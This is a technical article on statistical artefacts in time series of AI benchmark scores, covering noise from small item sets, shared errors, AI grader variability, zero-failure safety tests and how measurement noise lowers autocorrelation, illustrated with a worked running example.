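# Measurement artefacts in time series of benchmark scores

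## What a series of benchmark scores contains

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each test gives one number, such as 62% of questions answered correctly. People often want to know how that number changes, so they repeat the test. They may run it every day on a model in public use, at intervals during a new model's training, or each time a company releases a model. The scores, arranged by date, form a time series.

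Two statistics summarise most of what people want to know from a series of benchmark scores. The trend slope is how fast scores rise or fall, and the autocorrelation is how closely each score resembles the one before. Either can mislead even when calculated correctly. Scores on a test with few questions fluctuate by chance, a coarse scale turns gradual change into steps, and an error that affects many measurements at once can look like a change in the model. A pattern that comes from the test rather than the model is called a measurement artefact.

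### Items, attempts and grades

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and one try at an item by a model is an attempt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) instead uses "test item" and "trial", and uses "evaluation" for what many researchers call a benchmark. Language models usually choose each piece of their output at random from a weighted set of options, so an unchanged model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports 60,000 attempts at tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The score from a single run through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

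The simplest grading is pass or fail. A pass counts 1, a fail counts 0, and the score is the average:

score = (number of items passed) / (number of items)

A benchmark of 50 items, each marked right or wrong, can only produce scores that are multiples of 2%. Some tests give partial credit. When a question has no single right answer, a person or another AI model grades the response, often using a rubric, which is a short scale with written criteria for each level.

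### Three kinds of series

When a model is already in use, testers repeatedly run the same kind of test on the service to find out whether it has changed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), for instance, runs about a hundred small tests a day on models from several companies. The AI developer Anthropic reported such changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced complaints about its programming tool to three changes it had made in March and April 2026: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. At first, Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. One test in a wider set later showed a 3% drop from the instruction to write less.

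Safety testers face the same difficulty with much smaller numbers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks how to interpret a report that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. Kaplan starts with a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same model to see how much they differ. Testers need that figure to judge whether a rise of half a percentage point is large.

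Developers also test models repeatedly during training. They save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and test each one. They use the resulting curve to judge whether training is still improving the model and which of two training datasets works better, and to predict how a larger model would do. The curves are rough. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. *MaP* (2025) reports sharp drops and surges late in training, especially in mathematics and code, and curves that cross so often that it is hard to tell which training strategy is better. Some of this variation reflects real differences between checkpoints, though a developer choosing between datasets may reasonably treat it as noise.

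The *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) rewards benchmark designers for smooth, informative curves. Smoothness is a sensible goal, but it can make a result look more reliable than it is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the curve cannot show how much the result depends on which questions the benchmark contains.

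When a series spans successive releases, each point is a different model, and the aim is to measure how fast the field is progressing. A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of that progress because, as the research group Epoch AI explains, weak models all score near the bottom, strong ones all score near 100%, and models pass quickly through the range in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year on this scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and a year's gain is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper extends the trend three years ahead, to October 2028, and also proposes watching the series for a sudden acceleration. Other researchers plot time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, in the same way. Researchers also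 study trends within one family of models. *The Moving Target* (2026), for example, tracks scores on trust benchmarks across generations of open models, using a fixed sample of 200 items, and compares the changes with simulated ones in which nothing drifts.

### Autocorrelation and trend slope

Write yₜ for the score at time t and ȳ for the average of all the scores. The usual estimate of the trend slope is the slope of the straight line that fits the scores best by least squares:

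b = Σ (t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average of the test dates and the sums run over all measurements. The result is in points per day or per year. The dates need not be evenly spaced, which is one reason the slope is the standard statistic for model releases.

Autocorrelation is the correlation of the series with itself k steps earlier:

rₖ = Σ (yₜ − ȳ)(yₜ₋ₖ − ȳ) / Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²

The sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of scores k steps apart, and the sum in the denominator runs over all scores. At lag 1, a value near 1 means that a score above average usually follows another score above average. A value near 0 means that one score does not help predict the next. The autocorrelation is easier to interpret when the steps are of similar length. In a daily series each step is a day, but between releases it may be a week or half a year. A steady trend also raises the autocorrelation,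 because early scores all lie on one side of the average and late scores on the other. Analysts therefore often subtract the fitted line first.

One reason to compute these numbers is to tell drift from noise. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) put one physics question to a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. They fitted a line to the scores and found no drift (p = 0.303), but attributed about 20% of the variance to daily and weekly cycles. The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it looks. They found six significant peaks, but they tested about 88 frequencies separately at the 5% level, so about four should appear significant by chance.

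Positive autocorrelation also makes textbook error bars too narrow, because the usual standard error of a slope or an average assumes that deviations are independent. If scores have a lag 1 autocorrelation of 0.8 that fades geometrically at longer lags, 90 daily scores estimate the long-run average about as precisely as 10 independent scores would, and the textbook error bar is about a third of the width it should be. To avoid this, Tschisgale and Wulff used Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between nearby measurements, in their case up to a week apart.

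The third use is forecasting. A slope can extend the trend to later dates, as in the extrapolation to 2028. Autocorrelation indicates how long a departure from the average should last. If it is 0.8 at lag 1 and the score is 5 points above average one day, the best guess for the next day is 4 points above average.

### What goes into each score

All of this would be straightforward if yₜ were the quantity of interest. What a tester actually has is

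yₜ = round(θₜ + sₜ + eₜ)

where θₜ is the true score, sₜ the shared error, eₜ the measurement noise, and "round" moves the sum to the nearest value that the scale allows. The gap between neighbouring values is the step, h.

The true score, θₜ, is the average the model would get over unlimited attempts, either on the exact items in the test or on the wider class of questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because another equally good set of items would have given a different score. θₜ includes real changes in performance, such as a decline in the service, a gain from training or a daily rhythm.

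Measurement noise is the part of the error that is independent from one measurement to the next. Wang divides it into prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same item differently on different attempts, and data noise, which depends on which items happen to be in the test. This noise pulls the autocorrelation towards zero, so a lasting change in the model can look like random variation. It also makes the estimated slope less precise but does not bias it.

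Shared error affects several measurements alike, and the harm it does depends on how it changes over time. A constant shared error shifts the whole series and leaves both statistics unchanged. Kaplan relies on this when comparing a model before and after further training, because the AI judge's biases largely cancel if they are the same both times.

Human judges' standards can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The public record contains no prompt text, so harder questions may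 account for some of the rise, but the rise also appeared on easy English prompts and within the votes of the same person. Anyone who treated those votes as a measure of quality would have seen a false trend, a steady decline in models that had not changed.

A shared error that changes all at once produces a false step in the scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model on the same programming tasks scored 6 points higher with unlimited computing resources than under the strictest limits. A tester who moved to bigger machines halfway through a series could mistake the difference for an improved model. An error that lasts a few days and then fades, such as one caused by slow connections, creates autocorrelation unrelated to the model's ability. Adding more items does not remove these kinds of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026)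 splits scores into effects of the model, the item, the judge and the run, and finds that only adding judges, not items, reduces the effect of a judge's bias towards particular models.

Chance in the selection of items can cause either noise or shared error. If the tester draws new items each day, a hard batch on Monday has no effect on Tuesday's score, so the chance variation is noise. If the tester keeps the same items, a hard batch lowers every score in the series. This is a shared error when the scores are used to estimate performance on the wider class of questions, and it would not be visible even in a perfectly steady series.

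Finally, rounding can hide a small change for weeks and then show it as a jump, which can lead people to look for an event on that date. Sometimes rounding is a separate step, as when a website prints whole percentages or a grader must give an answer one of five levels. With pass/fail items, it is already part of the noise, because the number of passes is a whole number.

### A running example

An invented series makes it possible to follow each artefact with the truth in view. Suppose that a model's true score, on a wide class of tasks, moves around an average of 50% according to

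θₜ = 50 + 0.8 (θₜ₋₁ − 50) + uₜ

Each day, the deviation of the model's true score from its average is four fifths of the previous day's deviation plus a new random change uₜ, which has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The true score then has a standard deviation of 3 points, a lag 1 autocorrelation of 0.8, and no lasting trend. A tester measures it once a day with 50 newly drawn pass/fail items, one attempt each, and there is no shared error.

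| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average true score | 50% |
| Standard deviation of the true score | 3 points |
| Persistence (φ) | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation of the measurement noise | about 7 points |
| Standard deviation of the observed scores | about 7.7 points |
| Noise share (λ), noise variance over total observed variance | about 0.85 |
| Step (h) | 2 points |

The noise figure comes from the formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points. From one day to the next, the true score typically moves by about 2 points and the observed score by about 10. A drop from 56% on Monday to 46% on Tuesday is ordinary in this series, and nearly all of it comes from chance variation in the items and answers.

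## How much noise comes from few test items

In the running example, 50 new pass/fail items a day produce measurement noise of about 7 points, more than twice the spread of the true score. The 7 points come from the calculation behind most error bars on benchmark scores. It assumes that each test uses newly drawn items and that the items are unrelated, but many real series break one assumption or the other.

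### The binomial standard error

Suppose that a model passes a randomly drawn item with probability p, and count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The average result is p. A pass lies 1 − p above that average and a fail lies p below it, so the variance of one result (its average squared distance from the mean) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of passes among n items has variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the binomial standard error:

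√(p(1 − p) / n)

| Items | Score of 50% | Score of 90% | Score of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 4.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

Halving the noise takes four times as many items. When scores from two dates are compared, both are noisy, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of a single score. By the usual 5% convention, a difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. At a score of 50%, this requires a change of almost 20 points with 50 items and 4.4 points with 1,000.

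Even where the values in the last column are small, the failure rate can vary a lot by chance. A model that scores 98% on 200 items fails four of them on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so its failures could easily double from three one week to six the next.

### Noise from answers and noise from items

The binomial formula combines prediction noise (from varying answers) with data noise (from the choice of items). To separate them, write pᵢ for the probability that the model passes item i, and p̄ for the average of these probabilities. Wang splits the variance with a standard result, the law of total variance:

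p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the prediction variance and the second is the data variance. Dividing each by n and taking the square root gives the corresponding standard error.

Reusing the same test items throughout a time series removes the noise from drawing items, but not the noise from randomness in the model's answers. At the extremes, one model might have a 50% chance of passing every item, while another always passes half of the items and always fails the rest. Both have a true score of 50%, and with 50 newly drawn items both have a standard error of 7.1 points. If the tester keeps the same 50 items, the first model's score still varies with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, but the second model gets exactly the same score every time.

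Real models lie between these extremes. Wang found that the pass probabilities on many benchmarks roughly follow a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which the model almost always fails or almost always passes most items. Under that distribution the prediction variance is p(1 − p)/2, half of the total variance. A tester in the running example who kept the same 50 items would see day-to-day noise of 5 points instead of 7.

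Noise measurements on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, are a little lower. Wang gives an average total standard error of 2.2 points across 150 models, with a data noise component of 1.8. Subtracting the variances leaves a prediction noise of about 1.3 points. Repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues provide a direct check, because they used the same tasks and unchanged models. One model averaged 63.5% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, whereas the binomial formula gives 2.2.

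The binomial formula therefore overstates how much an unchanged model's score should vary on a fixed set of items. By that formula, a change between two dates on SWE-bench Verified must exceed about 6 points to be significant, but about 3.5 points are enough when only prediction noise is counted. A tester who uses the wider error bars will miss real declines. Data noise adds the same error to the scores on both dates, so it matters only for conclusions about programming tasks in general.

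The binomial formula overstates run-to-run variation more when fewer items are borderline for the model. In an extreme example, *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The model passed 42 tasks every time and failed six every time, so only two tasks varied. The average score was 87.2%, for which the binomial standard error is 4.7 points, but the results for individual tasks imply about 1.3 points. By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) tested a mid-range model, chosen because it was unreliable enough to expose variation, and 16 of 32 test points gave mixed results over five runs.

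The number of borderline items is also hard to measure. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model's results varied between repeated runs on 25% of 87 tasks. In a separate set of repeats on 50 of those tasks, with the same configuration, the share was 46%.

Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero does not remove prediction noise, though testers sometimes try it. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature zero, no lower than at normal settings. Small differences in the computer's arithmetic, which depend for instance on how the server groups requests, change an early word, and the attempts then diverge. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two identically run first attempts at 980 web-development tasks, also at temperature zero, and found that 113 tasks switched between pass and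 fail.

Counting such switches gives an estimate of prediction noise from only two runs. An item with pass probability pᵢ changes its result between two runs with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the prediction variance is half the share of items that switch. The WatchPoint figures give a variance of 0.058 and, if the tasks vary independently, a standard error of about 0.8 points.

### What repeated attempts can reduce

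When a model attempts each of n items K times, and the tester averages the results, the variance of the score becomes

(data variance)/n + (prediction variance)/(nK)

More attempts per item shrink only the second term. In the running example, if half the variance is data variance, five attempts at each of the 50 new items would lower the noise from 7.1 to 5.5 points, and no number of attempts could bring it below 5. Using the same 250 attempts on 250 different items would lower it to 3.2 points.

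With a fixed set of items, five attempts per item would cut the day-to-day noise from 5 points to 2.2, and further attempts would keep cutting it. Repeating the same items therefore helps a lot in detecting whether a service has changed, but measuring how good the model is on a wide class of tasks requires more items.

A common mistake is to count repeated attempts at the same item as separate items. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, runs each model on 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature zero. The answers hardly vary between repeats, so treating the 6,750 results as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

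Repeated attempts also let a tester measure the two kinds of noise, but the obvious calculations both have drawbacks. The first is to run the whole benchmark five times and take the variance of the five scores. The second is to compute the variance of the five results on each item and average over the items. In Wang's example with 100 items that are pure coin flips, both estimates are right on average, but the variance of the first is about 500 times that of the second. The second assumes that attempts on different items vary independently. If a slow server makes many items fail on the same day, the estimate will leave out that extra variation, which has to be modelled separately.

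Data variance also needs a correction. An average over a few attempts still contains prediction noise, so the item averages vary more than the items' difficulty does. Wang corrects for this by subtracting the prediction variance divided by K, the number of attempts per item. Without this correction, the estimated data variance for a comparison of two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had a typical error of 70% with five attempts per item, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

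### Comparing two dates item by item

If the same items appear on both dates, a tester can make a paired comparison by subtracting the scores item by item and averaging the differences. An item that is hard on Monday is usually hard on Friday too, so the subtraction cancels out its difficulty. As Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* explains, the standard error of the difference gets smaller as the correlation between the two sets of item scores rises.

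For pass/fail items, only those that switch carry any information. If a share a of the items went from pass to fail and a share b from fail to pass, the score fell by a − b, and the standard error of that fall is

√((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

Suppose a model scores 72% on 200 items one week and 68% on the same items the next, with 12 answers changing from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Treating the two tests as independent gives a standard error of 4.6 points for the difference, so a 4-point fall would be unremarkable. The paired standard error is 2.0 points, so the fall is about two standard errors.

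Pairing helps more when the tester also averages over attempts. For models scoring 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the smallest significant difference between two models is 12 points without pairing and 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging reduces it to 2 to 4 points, because pairing cancels the problem difficulty common to both models and leaves little data noise. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang estimates that the data part of the paired standard error is 0.22 points, while the total is 1.9.

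Neighbouring checkpoints in a series can serve as repeated attempts at the same test items. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, a paired comparison found a difference of 1.7 standard errors, which rose to 3.5 after averaging each item's results over five consecutive checkpoints. This averaging also blurs real changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so it is better for detecting slow trends than sudden changes.

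Pairing requires the same items throughout a long series, and models may learn those items if they leak into training data. Using new items each time avoids this problem but brings back the full binomial noise.

### Why the usual error bars fail on small tests

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which an average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The standard error is calculated from the observed score because p is unknown, which makes the interval unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, a model that passes 49 of 50 items gets an interval from 94.1% to 101.9%, and if it passes all 50, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

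These failures are common for a strong model. If the true score is 98%, the model will pass all 50 items in 36% of tests, and each time the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, which is wrong. As a result, the 95% interval contains the true score only about 64% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 tests of each accuracy at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 items. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also fell short of 95%.

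For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two simple replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true score p for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at p instead of at the observed score. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all true scores as equally likely. After s passes in n items, the true score has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 49 passes out of 50, the Wilson interval is 89.5% to 99.6%, and the Bayesian interval is almost the same. For 50 out of 50, the Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100%.

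Researchers agree less about paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the two sets of results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in further simulations that this method performs worse with more than about 125 items, and prefers an interval by Bonett and Price. The Bonett and Price method adds one imaginary item to the items lost and one to the items gained, then applies the ordinary formula. In the example with 12 items lost and four gained, it gives a range from a rise of 0.1 points to a fall of 8.0 points, so the apparent decline just misses significance. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

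### Items that rise and fall together

All of these formulas count items as independent. Benchmarks often contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one text or many variations on one template, and a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. The standard correction divides the number of items by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group.

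*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.90. This gives a design effect of about 40, so the whole benchmark holds as much information as roughly 130 independent questions. Accounting for the correlation widens an error bar of ±1.2 points to ±7.5. Three leading models score within a point of each other, so their scores don't show which is best.

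Relatedness matters less when the tester compares the same items on two dates, as long as the change is spread evenly. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models of similar rank on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with 14 subjects. The typical design effect was 1.88, but it was 31.5 for one pair whose difference came mostly from particular subjects. An update that affects only a model's legal knowledge would likewise produce a large design effect in a time series.

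Standard corrections for grouped items tend to understate the error when there are few groups, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out for benchmarks that draw their items from only two to ten sources. In the clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual correction also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size.

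### Noise from AI graders

An AI model that grades the same answer twice can give it two different scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older OpenAI models grade answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 45% of the variance in the scores came from the grader's randomness. *ListQA* (2026) seems to show the opposite, since regrading 9,045 answers five times moved a model's average by less than 0.2 points on a 100-point scale.

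The number of items explains much of the gap. Random grading errors average out just like prediction noise, so they are mainly a problem for small tests. If the grader's random error on one answer has a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale, the average score has a standard error of 0.19 points over 29 answers and 0.01 points over 9,045.

Repeated grading does much less to reduce errors that a grader makes consistently. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an answer by the same model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same pattern in essay grading. Most of the AI graders were highly consistent after one pass, but on three of four essay sets even the best of them differed more from the reference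 scores than two trained human raters did from each other.

Graders sometimes disagree about particular models, which limits comparisons across releases. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the smallest detectable difference between two models, with one grader and 30 items, was 0.58 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale. With unlimited items it would still be 0.40 to 1.09. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28. These figures come from a general-purpose rubric and a panel that included a deliberately weak grader, so a well-designed test can detect smaller differences. Asking graders which of two answers is better nearly removed the disagreement between them, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often. Testers can balance that bias by showing each pair in both orders.

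When one model is tested daily, a grader's constant bias cancels out of comparisons between days only if the grader stays the same. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five AI graders score the same answers to 820 problems. The graders ranked the models almost identically but differed in leniency by up to 8.2 points, so switching graders partway through a time series could create a large false jump in the scores.

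An AI grader can agree closely with people and still produce false positives in significance tests. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference and found that, for ratings on a short scale, false positives were most frequent when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a precise grader adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one side can appear statistically significant. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of at least 15 answers. The tester then estimates the AI grader's average error from that sample and subtracts it from the full set of scores. In a time series, the sample should include answers from each period, since the grader's error may differ between versions of the model.

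Testers who measure grader noise should also check that each repeat grading produces a new grade. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service at first returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeat gradings, which made the random noise appear to be zero.

### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often look for behaviour so rare that the expected number of failures is close to zero. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

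p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule of three to common safety benchmarks. Zero failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 trials | Chance in 2,100 trials | Chance in 10,000 trials |
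|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a test with 520 new prompts each day would find no failures on about three days in five. A first failure after several days without one would therefore be weak evidence that the model had changed. Detecting a change takes far more data than setting an upper limit. Kaur calculates that 299 trials are enough to make a result with no failures unlikely when the true rate is 1%, but that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,670 trials in each sample. Detecting the rise from 0.4% to 0.9% in Kaplan's example would take about 4,000 answers on each date.

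In these formulas, n is the number of independent trials, which in safety tests is usually smaller than the number of responses. A hundred probes from one expert, each building on the last, count as one trial. Prompts also often come from a small number of templates. If the 520 prompts fall into groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they are equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats substituting this smaller number for n as a rough guide and recommends modelling the groups directly.

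In Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, the rate of harmful output depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. The company tested 328 prompts with five responses each, and reported four prompts with at least one response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. The published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

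Repeating a test on the same prompts can add little evidence that a model is free of failures. Thirty days without a failure on the same 520 prompts amount to 15,600 responses, but if the model fails only on unusual prompts that the set doesn't contain, the last 29 days add almost no evidence to the first.

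## How noise and shared errors change autocorrelation

In the running example, 80% of any deviation in the true score carries over to the next day, but the lag 1 autocorrelation of the observed scores is only about 0.12. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model's performance on one day is almost unrelated to its performance on the next. Other features of a test can raise the autocorrelation instead, to nearly 0.9 even for a model that never changes.

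### Why independent noise lowers autocorrelation

Ignore shared error and rounding for now, so that the observed score is yₜ = θₜ + eₜ. The lag 1 autocorrelation is the covariance between neighbouring scores (the average product of their deviations from the mean) divided by the variance. The covariance has four parts:

Cov(yₜ, yₜ₋₁) = Cov(θₜ, θₜ₋₁) + Cov(θₜ, eₜ₋₁) + Cov(eₜ, θₜ₋₁) + Cov(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

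The noise is unrelated to the true score and to the noise on other days, so the last three parts are zero. The first equals φ Var(θ), because a fraction φ of each deviation carries over. The variance, however, contains the noise in full, and dividing by it gives

r₁ = φ Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(e)) = (1 − λ)φ

The autocorrelation at lag k is (1 − λ)φᵏ. The table applies this formula to several ways of running the daily test, under the assumption that the true score on a fixed set of items moves just as it does on the wide class of tasks.

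| Daily test | Noise (standard deviation) | Noise share (λ) | Lag 1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 new items, one attempt each | 7.1 points | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Same 50 items, one attempt each | 5.0 points | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Same 50 items, five attempts each | 2.2 points | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 500 new items, one attempt each | 2.2 points | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 5,000 new items, one attempt each | 0.7 points | 0.05 | 0.76 |

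Running the test for more days makes the measured persistence more precise but does not correct the error caused by noise. Dedecker, Samson and Taupin (2011), in *Estimation in Autoregressive Model with Measurement Error*, simulated series with a true persistence of 0.5 and added noise with 0.5, 1.5 or 3 times the variance of the true series. The formula predicts measured values of 0.33, 0.20 and 0.125. The simulations gave about 0.33, 0.20 and 0.12 with both 1,000 and 10,000 time points.

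A constant error does not lower the measured autocorrelation. Zhang and Yi (2020) proved in *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models* that an error that multiplies the true score by a varying amount does. A benchmark has such an error when the share of attempts that time out varies from day to day and the tester counts timeouts as failures. If the share of attempts that don't time out has a standard deviation of 5% of its average, the measured autocorrelation in the running example would fall from 0.8 to about 0.47, even with an unlimited number of items.

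Whether a disturbance counts as noise also depends on how often the tester measures. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, make this point about moods: a snack or a song may affect how someone feels from one minute to the next, but not from one day to the next. Similarly, an hour of overload on a company's servers lowers several scores in a row if the tester measures every ten minutes. In a daily series it lowers only one score, so it reduces the autocorrelation just as noise does, even though users really did get worse answers during that hour. The noise share that matters for autocorrelation can therefore be larger than the one calculated from the number of items.

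### A low start and a slow decay

Noise lowers the autocorrelation at every lag by the same factor, 1 − λ, but it doesn't change how quickly the values fall from one lag to the next. In the running example, they still shrink by a fifth with each extra day. A tester who measures 0.12 at lag 1 and assumes no noise would expect 0.12² at lag 2, which is close to zero.

| Lag | True score | Observed scores | Expected from 0.12 if there were no noise |
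|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 days | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 days | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 7 days | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

This pattern of a low start and a slow decay is typical of what statisticians call an ARMA(1,1) process, for "autoregressive moving average". To see why noise produces one, measure all scores as deviations from the mean and subtract φ times yesterday's score from today's:

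yₜ − φyₜ₋₁ = uₜ + eₜ − φeₜ₋₁

Here uₜ is the new random change in the true score. The right-hand side for today and the right-hand side for yesterday both contain yesterday's noise, eₜ₋₁, so they are correlated. Today's and the day before yesterday's have nothing in common. A series that is correlated at lag 1 and at no other lag is a moving average process of order 1, and its values can always be written as ηₜ − βηₜ₋₁, where ηₜ is a new series of independent shocks. The observed scores therefore follow

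yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + ηₜ − βηₜ₋₁

Granger and Morris proved a general version of this in 1976. In the running example, β is about 0.70, which nearly cancels the φ of 0.80, so the scores look almost random and are hard to forecast. Always predicting a score of 50% gives a typical error of 7.7 points, and the best possible forecast from the entire history of scores only reduces that to 7.6.

A measured autocorrelation also gives a misleading idea of how long a problem lasts. Astronomers often convert persistence, φ, into a timescale, −1/ln φ, the time a deviation takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. In *Novel SIMEX algorithm for autoregressive models to estimate AGN variability*, Elorrieta, Palma and colleagues (2025) study such timescales in the flickering light of matter around giant black holes, where the timescale may be related to the black hole's mass. They list additive noise among the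 three main reasons standard estimates are biased. In the running example, the true timescale is 4.5 days, but the measured autocorrelation of 0.12 gives about 11 hours.

Error bars can be too narrow for the same reason. *Autocorrelated Measurement Processes and Inference for Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (Lambert, Lei and colleagues, 2022) shows that when deviations from a constant mean have a persistence of ρ, the variance of the estimated mean is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the deviations were independent. A tester who uses the measured 0.12 for ρ will multiply the variance by 1.28. The correct factor for the running example, which adds up the autocorrelations at all lags, is 2.22, so the tester's error bar for the long-run average would still be about a quarter too narrow.

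In principle, the true persistence can be calculated from the decay, since dividing the autocorrelation at lag 2 by that at lag 1 gives exactly 0.8. But each measured autocorrelation has a standard error of roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of time points, or about 0.1 for 90 days. When the two autocorrelations are only 0.12 and 0.10, estimating their ratio to within 0.1 would take on the order of 10,000 daily scores. Statistical models that estimate noise and persistence together, which a later section covers, do better when they have outside information about the noise.

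### Moods, trembling hands and GPT-4o

Psychologists often use autocorrelation to measure emotional inertia, the tendency of a mood to last. Schuurman and colleagues reanalysed the diaries of eight women who had rated their mood from 1 to 100 every day for about three months. They fitted a standard model that ignores noise, then one that includes it. The second model attributed between 34% and 50% of the variance in each woman's ratings to noise, and it estimated higher persistence than the first for seven of the eight.

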